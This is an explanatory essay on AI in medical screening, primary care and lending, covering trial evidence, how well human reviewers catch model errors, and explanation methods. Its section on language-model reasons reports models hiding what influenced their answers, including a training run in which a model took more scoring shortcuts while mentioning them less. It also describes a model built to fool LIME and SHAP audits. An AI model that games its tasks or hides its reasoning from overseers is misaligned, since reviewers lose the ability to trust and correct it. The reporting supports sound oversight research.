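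In Microsoft's next test, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessment of who needs care first with the physicians' own. But the simulated emergency cases came from the same hospital's records, through a database called MIMIC-IV-ED, so success there would not show how well the system works elsewhere. Google has already tried its own system, AMIE, at the hospital in a study of 98 patients. AMIE took their histories by text before an appointment while a physician watched each conversation live. The study tested whether this arrangement was workable, and it was too small to show whether patients did better.

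### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the best evidence in favour of AI comes from real screening programmes. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The software also helped the radiologists read the scans, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

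The MASAI breast-screening trial divided the work between software and people in advance, which hardly any of the experiments in the Vaccaro review had done. The software determined how much human attention each scan received, but a person still read every one. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

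*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that, with all the women included, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The organisation's experts consider this a sign of real benefit, but it isn't proof, because screening also finds some tumours that would never have caused harm, and those also tend to be small.

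The trial's latest results, published in 2026, include the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. If AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and it did. The share of cancers that screening caught was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

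In the MASAI trial, AI allowed one radiologist to do much of the work of two without a measurable loss of safety, and probably with some gain. Nobody yet knows whether using AI this way reduces deaths from breast cancer. The result also comes from only one version of the software. In a study of Norwegian screening records, a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version MASAI used. With either version, fewer than half of the interval cancers had received the top score on the earlier scan. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the remaining scans.

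### Primary care in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, reads an officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. But physicians identified those errors from the records, so the tool could have made care look better than it was by improving the officers' notes.

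A later randomised trial measured patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

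After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. This differs from the unadjusted result because the trial randomised officers instead of patients, and the two groups of officers saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, the officers with AI saw 329 patients and the others saw 24. The adjustment accounts for such differences. The result is still compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

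Reviewers rated the AI group's records clearly better, with odds of approval about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But there was no measurable difference in patients' health. Two plausible reasons are that many people with a fever or a cough recover whatever the clinic does, and that Penda already audited its officers' work, which left less to improve.

The officers also didn't take much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. A more accurate model would not by itself solve that problem. The model in this trial, GPT-4o, is well behind current ones, so the trial is a poor guide to what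 a newer model could add if officers followed its advice.

The tool cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15, so a clinic might reasonably keep it even without proof that it improves health. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool. Detecting a modest effect on such rare events would require a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

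### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A single accuracy figure can hide failure on rare cases. Fewer than one in 100 women at a screening has breast cancer, so software that cleared everyone would be more than 99% accurate and find no cancers. MASAI therefore reports separately how many cancers screening caught and how many healthy women it cleared. When a test covers several diseases, an average across them can still hide failure on the rarer ones.

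A model can also do well where it was developed and less well elsewhere. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a model on X-rays from two sources. It scored 0.93 on X-rays from those sources and 0.82 on X-rays from a third, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models in the study could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, part of the model's accuracy may have come from recognising the hospital rather than signs of the disease.

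A wrong target is the most serious omission, because more data and a better model can't correct it. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as additional nurses and appointments. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, assuming that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients at a large hospital with their actual health.

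The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the same level of illness, hospitals and doctors had spent less on Black patients, who on average had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the algorithm had ranked people by illness, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

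This algorithm would have passed an audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs. The researchers discovered the problem because they could compare its scores with other measures of health. Working with the developer, they changed the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

### Do the medical results apply to lending?

The general findings about people and rules probably apply to lending too. They come from many fields, and a loan decision is a choice between fixed options, the kind of task on which people working with models did worst. The percentages from medicine don't apply, because a doctor tries to identify an illness the patient already has, whereas a lender tries to predict future events, such as a borrower losing a job. No model can predict those events with certainty, so some borrowers would default even if the lender's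 probabilities were perfect.

Lenders also seldom learn whether a refusal was right, whereas doctors usually find out about a missed cancer. If a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of those borrowers default, it knows it was right about the other 665. Its accuracy across all 1,000 applicants would be 96.5% if everyone it refused would have defaulted, and 66.5% if they would all have repaid. The lender can't tell from its own records where in that range its accuracy falls.

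This gap can also mislead a model trained on past loans. Loan officers might refuse most applicants with short credit histories but approve a few who explain themselves well in an interview. If those few repay, a model trained on the files but not the interviews would learn that short histories are safe. It would look excellent when tested on the old loans, but it would start approving people the officers would have refused for good reason.

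*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to compare a model with human decision-makers when files are assigned to them at random. Suppose two loan officers each receive 100 similar applicants, and the lenient one approves 90 while the strict one approves 80. The lender knows how the lenient officer's 90 loans turned out. It can have the model pick the ten riskiest to refuse, then compare defaults among the remaining 80 with defaults among the strict officer's 80. If the model's group has fewer, the model was better than the strict officer at choosing whom to refuse. The method can't be used to assess the ten applicants whom the lenient officer turned down.

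To learn how often refused applicants would default, a lender has to approve some of them at random. If the lender gains $300 on a repaid loan and loses $2,700 on a default, as in the earlier example, and 25% of refused applicants would default, each of these loans loses $450 on average. A sample of 200 would cost $90,000 and measure the group's default rate to within about six percentage points. That is a lot for a small credit union but little for a bank that refuses hundreds of thousands of people a year. The bank would also have to consider the harm to borrowers, because a default damages their credit records.

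A lending model can also be trained on the wrong target, as the hospital algorithm was. If the target is repayment, a loan counts as a success when the borrower pays on time, even if they skipped meals or borrowed elsewhere to do it. The lender's data record the payment but usually not how the borrower found the money.

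## Whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

Human reviewers of a model's output include the physicians who check Doctronic's renewals, the medical directors who sign insurers' refusals and the loan officers who handle borderline applications. Whether they reduce the model's errors depends on how often the model is wrong and how well they review its output.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and spoils a share w of the correct outputs. The final error rate combines the errors the reviewer missed with those the reviewer introduced:

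e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, and a reviewer corrects 40% of the errors but changes 3% of the correct decisions to wrong ones. The reviewer fixes 200 of the 500 wrong decisions and spoils 285 of the 9,500 right ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%, even though the reviewer is about 13 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one.

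Review reduces the number of errors only if

w < e × c / (1 − e).

A reviewer has to be more cautious about overriding a more accurate model. In this example the limit is 2.1%. If the developer improves the model until it is wrong only 1% of the time, and the reviewer still corrects 40% of the errors, the limit falls to about 0.4%.

Some errors do much more harm than others, so fewer errors do not always mean less harm. If the 200 corrected decisions were missed cancers and the 285 new mistakes were unnecessary follow-up tests, most patients would welcome the review. A reviewer who removed 200 false alarms but added 50 missed cancers would cut the number of errors by 150 and probably do more harm than good. A hospital or bank therefore needs to know c and w for each type of error.

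### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Researchers can estimate c by planting errors in a model's output and counting how many people follow them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025.

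The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given the flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. If the whole difference in diagnoses came from the three altered cases, these physicians were right in about 62% of those, which would be the value of c. It would probably be lower among those who read the advice, since some physicians avoided the errors by never looking at it.

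The trial doesn't show how much harm the bad advice did compared with no advice, because the comparison group received good advice from ChatGPT, which may account for part of the gap between the groups. The planted errors were also far more common than a clinic would tolerate. A physician who spots one absurd recommendation has reason to distrust the next, so physicians could well catch a smaller share of errors where errors are rare.

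### Bankers and recruiters with a biased model

In an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources staff in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined whether professionals correct a model that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of numbers as possible in five minutes. They also played a game in which they borrowed 100 points, turned them into 300 and chose how much to pay back. The bankers and recruiters then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

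Some professionals decided without a model. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the people who saw the generic model's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Having a person make the final choice did not remove the generic model's bias. Professionals followed that model as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair model, while those who used the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians.

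Yet the professionals gave little weight to either model. Even when a model graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A shorter paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, calls this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice. The table compares the results of the professionals' choices with the results of always following the model.

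| Task and model | Professionals with the model | Always following the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic (points repaid) | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair (points repaid) | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic (sums completed) | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair (sums completed) | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Professionals without a model averaged 109.1 points and 59.1 sums, no better than picking applicants at random. Professionals had little basis for overriding the models, and their overrides made many good recommendations worse. The models' lead is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same applicants.

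Following the generic model was also more profitable, so a bank that judged its reviewers only by repayments would push them towards the model that discriminates. In follow-up interviews, participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

Real loan officers may do better than these results suggest. The participants knew only six facts about each applicant, including a score for an interview they had not conducted. A loan officer who can telephone an applicant may learn something that isn't in the model's data.

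### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

People can also use a model badly while trying to take it seriously. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They sometimes saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both or neither. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

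The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. The AI's estimates improved their accuracy when it was confident that a disease was absent and reduced their accuracy when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

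The study attributes the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated its estimate as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, odds of 1 to 9, and a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability at 4/13, or 31%. If the AI's estimate is high only because of the same shadow, the probability should stay at 31%. A radiologist who counts the estimate as new evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and reaches 64%. One who also gives the AI too little weight, and multiplies by only 2, still reaches 47%.

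A reviewer can therefore rely on a model too little and still be misled by it. The study's analysis shows that underweighting alone would only waste some of the AI's value. The double counting makes some decisions worse than they would have been without AI.

The AI in this experiment was an academic model from 2019. A current model would probably make fewer uncertain predictions, so its estimates would do harm in fewer cases. But the double counting is a human mistake that a better model doesn't correct. The mistake is also consistent with the pooled experiments, in which people working with AI often did worse than the AI alone.

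### Why reviewers miss errors

The most obvious reason reviewers miss a model's errors is lack of time. Cigna's reviewers, for example, reportedly spent 1.2 seconds per claim. A thorough check can take as long as deciding the case from scratch, and then the deployer saves nothing by using the model. But lack of time is not the only reason, because the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes a case and still followed bad advice.

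Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. A reviewer who reads 40 files a day from a model with a 1% error rate sees about one error every two and a half days. If the reviewer corrects 40% of those errors, that is about one correction every six working days. On all the other days, agreeing with the model on every file would have given the same result. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, cites surveys of office workers which found that people with more confidence in an AI tool put less effort into checking its output.

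Many reviewers have no information beyond what the model used, like a doctor who reads only a patient's chat with Doctronic's AI. Reviewers also seldom learn how their decisions turned out. The bankers and recruiters told the Joint Research Centre that without this feedback they could not judge their own performance or the model's. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model.

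Fear of blame also discourages reviewers from overriding the model. A reviewer who wrongly overrides it has made the mistake alone, while one who wrongly follows it can point to a system the employer bought and approved. Employers can add to this pressure with targets like the one reported at naviHealth. Reviewers then override less often, which lowers both w and c.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

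A person who works with a model every day may get worse at the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

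After doctors began using AI in some colonoscopies, the share of their unassisted colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A loss of skill on this scale would also matter when people review a model's outputs. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs, the reviewer reduces the total number of errors by correcting 40% of the model's mistakes. A reviewer who corrects only 30% of them increases the total.

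However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age. But busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they search for growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that withdrawal time could have affected the detection rate significantly.

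The results with AI also raise doubts about whether lost skill explains the decline. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it in the earlier period. Lost skill could explain a decline in examinations without AI, but it less easily explains why doctors using AI did no better than before. A change in patients or workload could explain both results. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% may also be due to chance.

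By contrast, a longer study found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the study team included developers of the software, and none of the doctors were beginners.

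The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, so the risk is plausible but not yet convincingly demonstrated. Trainees may face a greater risk, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". They never develop an ability because AI does the work that normally teaches it. Studies of experienced doctors can't detect this, and a hospital might not notice it until those trainees had become its reviewers.

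### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best evidence is for warning reviewers about individual outputs. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, next to each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, although the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

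The traffic light gives reviewers some of the independent information they usually lack. But the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the other models had a good chance of spotting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, in which case the light will be green despite the error.

Another option is to have people review only the cases where the model is uncertain. Suppose 350 of the 500 errors in the first example are among the 2,000 cases where the model is least confident. If the reviewer reads only those, a fifth of the cases, and c and w are unchanged, they correct 140 errors and spoil about 50 correct outputs. The error rate falls to 4.1%, compared with 5.85% when the same person reviews everything. Sweden's MASAI trial used a similar idea when it assigned a second radiologist only to the highest-risk scans.

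Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists used the AI's estimates worst when the AI was unsure, so the reviewer should often judge those cases without seeing its output. They calculated that either the radiologist alone or the AI alone should decide most cases, and that few should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. This would change if radiologists learned to combine the AI's estimates correctly with their own assessments.

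HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that a reviewer who has only the model's data may be no better at these cases than the model. The lender should therefore give the reviewer the time and means to find out more.

Selective review doesn't catch the other 150 errors, because the model had high confidence in those predictions. An error in the model's target, such as the hospital algorithm's use of cost in place of illness, won't show up as low confidence either.

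Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the output is a popular idea with mixed support. Fregosi and colleagues cite research in which forcing people to slow down reduced automation bias. But in the Agarwal experiment, 35 of the radiologists read each case without AI first, and the study found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnosis. Recording judgements first still helps a deployer estimate c and w. In 2025, Fregosi and colleagues described a test of another approach, in which software presents arguments for two competing diagnoses, but they were still collecting data.

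Audits of random samples can find the confident errors that selective review misses. If a second expert re-examines 500 of the 10,000 cases without knowing the first decision, the deployer can estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points. At an error rate of 1%, the sample would contain only about five errors, so auditing a model that accurate requires a much larger sample. An audit corrects few cases, but it shows whether the rest of the process works.

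Override rates are the easiest thing to measure and the easiest to misread. For a choice between two options, such as approval and refusal, the share of outputs that reviewers override is

e × c + (1 − e) × w.

In the first example, the override rate is 4.85%. A nearly perfect reviewer, who corrected 97% of the model's errors and overrode none of its correct outputs, would have the same rate. A very low rate is more informative. If an audit finds that the model is wrong in 5% of cases and staff override it in only 0.5% of cases, they are catching at most one error in ten.

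Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor overrides and let reviewers explain them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Both measures would supply the missing feedback. But if reviewers must explain only their overrides, agreeing with the model becomes easier than overriding it. A deployer could avoid this by also asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their agreements.

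### Can a duty to review make a bad system acceptable?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) writes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against risks such as algorithmic bias, and EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a US scholar of government algorithms, argues that such rules can do damage. He compared what reviewers are expected to do under 41 policies with the evidence on what they can do.

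Green argues that people mostly can't perform the checks that human oversight policies assign to them. The policies still reassure the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed or controversial system that people would have rejected without the promise of a human check. When the system fails, the blame can fall on the reviewer instead of the people who chose it. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start using it.

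Defenders of review can reply that its quality can improve. Deployers can measure c and w, and the second trial by Qazi and colleagues shows that a fairly simple change can raise reviewers' performance. Even a reviewer who catches only 40% of wrongful refusals makes a great difference to the people affected, provided the reviewer doesn't wrongly refuse as many others.

This is a good reply to the claim that people can't review a model's output, but not to the concern about false reassurance. An insurer can comply with the Texas and California rules on refusals without knowing how many of the software's mistakes its clinicians catch. Until someone measures that, the public has little reason to feel protected by a clinician's signature.

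Green and the defenders of review could agree on requiring measurements of how often reviewers catch a model's errors. Until the results came in, Green would hold the system back, while a regulator with more faith in reviewers would let it run. They might not have to wait long. An insurer could take several hundred old requests that a panel of specialists has already decided, add software recommendations, a known share of them wrong, and see what its medical directors do.

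## Opacity and the explanations offered for it

A reviewer considering whether to override a model and an applicant who has just been refused both want to know why the model produced its output, but often neither can find out. This kind of opacity depends on who is asking. The developer of a credit score may know exactly why someone scored badly, while the bank employee who tells them the result does not.

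### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016). Companies and governments keep some systems secret on purpose. Others are open to inspection, but most people lack the technical knowledge to understand them. Machine learning can also produce models that even specialists can't follow, because of how the algorithms work and the scale at which they operate.

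Secrecy can be remedied by disclosure. A company can publish its method or, if it has a legitimate secret, show it to a regulator or court in confidence. But disclosure does little for an applicant who can't read code. She needs a plain-language explanation or an expert acting for her. Even the expert will struggle if the model combines thousands of inputs in a way nobody can summarise. In that case the developer has to build a simpler model or use a second program to approximate the original.

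People can easily confuse secrecy with complexity and apply the wrong remedy. Publishing the billions of numbers inside a language model ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model any less complex. A lender may also claim that its score is too complicated to explain when it actually doesn't want competitors to see a fairly short table of points.

### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a lender predicts default from two facts, the share of an applicant's card limits that she uses (u) and her years of credit history (y). The model calculates the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, as

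−3 + 3u − 0.1y.

An applicant who uses 80% of her credit limits and has two years of history gets log-odds of −3 + 2.4 − 0.2 = −0.8, or a 31% probability of default. The lender's threshold is 10%, so it refuses her. The refusal has several correct explanations, even though the model is simple and not secret.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. With the same history, the applicant would reach a 10% probability (log-odds of about −2.2) by using about 33% of her limits. With the same card use, she would need about 16 years of history, which means waiting another 14. She could also cut her card use to 40% and wait two years. The lender has to choose which of these to tell her, and the most useful is usually one she can act on. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in 2017, partly because a company can give them without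 revealing its model.

A counterfactual describes how the model behaves, though, and following it may not make anyone a safer borrower. If the applicant owes $8,000 on cards with limits totaling $10,000, she would have to pay off about $4,700 to bring her balance down to about 33% of her limits. She would also reach about 33% if her card companies raised her total limits to $24,000, even though she would still owe $8,000.

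Another answer is an attribution, which divides the score among the inputs and requires comparing the refused applicant with someone else. An approved applicant who uses 30% of her limits and has ten years of history has log-odds of −3.1, a default risk of about 4%. The refused applicant's log-odds are 2.3 higher. Heavier card use accounts for 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 of the difference, and shorter history for 0.1 × 8 = 0.8.

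The division is less obvious in percentages, because the effect of one fact depends on the other. Starting from the approved applicant, raising card use to 80% adds 12.5 percentage points to the risk, and then shortening the history to two years adds 14.2. If the history is shortened first, it adds 4.8 points, and the heavier card use then adds 21.9. A Shapley attribution, based on the economist Lloyd Shapley's work on sharing the gains from cooperation, averages over the possible orders, giving 17.2 points for card use and 9.5 for history. A model with 20 inputs has more than two quintillion possible orders, so software uses shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

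The third answer is the list of reasons in an adverse action notice. For this applicant it might read "proportion of balances to credit limits" and "length of credit history". She can tell from the list what counted against her, but not whether to pay off $500 or $5,000.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the decision? | Using about 33% of her limits, or having about 16 years of history |
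| Shapley attribution | How much did each fact add, compared with a chosen reference? | 1.5 for card use and 0.8 for history, in log-odds |
| Adverse action notice | What were the main reasons? | Card use and length of history |

None of the three methods checks whether the data are correct. If a bank has failed to report one of her credit limits, as in the FDIC's example, her true card use may be far below 80%, and each method will accurately explain a wrong score. She can spot the mistake only if the lender also tells her the figure it used. The methods also don't establish that card use is a good reason to refuse someone.

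To explain a complex model's decision, software has to feed the model altered versions of the application and observe the results, because there is no simple formula from which to read the weights. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's answers around one case, while SHAP estimates each factor's contribution using Shapley values. Many of the altered applications look unlike any real one, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built a model that detected such applications and decided them on harmless factors, while deciding real cases on race or gender alone. The explanations often pointed to the harmless factors. An auditor who suspects discrimination should therefore compare outcomes for real applicants rather than rely on these explanations.

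### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write out reasons for its answer in fluent prose, but these techniques may still be needed. The text is another output of the model, and the factors it mentions may not be the ones that determined the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even where it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a similar problem in models that write long reasoning before they answer. They added hints to questions, and in cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the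 hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) provides more recent evidence of how training can make this worse. To estimate the effect of training a model on its written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run, separate from any production model. It looked for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high mark without doing the task properly.

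According to the report passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training. The model did not take fewer shortcuts, and features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

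Nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its reasoning at the end, so the reasoning remained worth reading. The finding also comes from a single small run. But an insurer could easily cause the same problem. If its reviewers reject draft assessments that mention a treatment's cost, and the developer trains the model on those verdicts, the drafts may stop mentioning cost even though it still influences the recommendations.

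A deployer can test whether an AI system's stated reasons leave out something that influenced its recommendation. It can submit the same insurance claim many times, changing only one fact, such as the patient's address. If the recommendation changes with the address but the stated reasons never mention it, the reasons are incomplete. Each version has to be submitted many times because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The test can detect only the influences that someone thinks to check.

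### Do explanations help reviewers?

The pooled experiments on people working with AI found no significant benefit from explanations, although seeing the reasons for an output might be expected to help a reviewer catch more errors. Studies that planted errors suggest why explanations didn't help.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to find the causes of sudden breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. Other models were deliberately biased; one diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be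 due to chance.

The heat maps for the biased models sometimes highlighted areas unrelated to the lungs, but most clinicians didn't treat this as the warning it should have been. A heat map shows where a model found something but not what it found, so readers have to guess, and those who already believe the diagnosis can usually come up with a reason for the highlighting.

Simple models don't solve the problem on their own. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked thousands of people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's full formula, and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output. However, people who were shown a formula were worse at noticing when the model had badly mispriced an unusual apartment, apparently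 because they had too much information to take in.

The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so a trained underwriter might do better. Still, both results suggest that a deployer should test explanations with planted errors before counting them as a safeguard. Reviewers would probably catch more errors with an explanation they can check against the file, such as a stated income of $2,100 a month when the payslip shows $4,100, than with a heat map or a list of weights.

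### Should lenders and hospitals use only models people can understand?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining complex models is the wrong goal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that an explanation produced afterwards can't be completely faithful to the model, because one that matched it in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are.

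Rudin argues that developers should build models that people can read directly, such as a points table or a few rules. She says that for tables of meaningful facts, such as credit files, these models often lose little or no accuracy, despite the usual objection that they predict less well. Many different models typically fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. Her team tested this in a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The team reported that the readable model it submitted for home-equity loans was about as accurate as the complex models it had tried.

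The philosopher Alex John London defends the opposite priority for medicine, accuracy over explanation, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. They relied on evidence that these drugs helped patients. Medicine also has a long record of convincing explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London would therefore judge a diagnostic model by careful tests of its accuracy for a specific use, and accept opacity if the model passes.

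*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. But a set of readable rules learned from the same data linked asthma to a lower risk of death. This was because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that acted on the pattern would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The researchers rejected the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and nobody could check.

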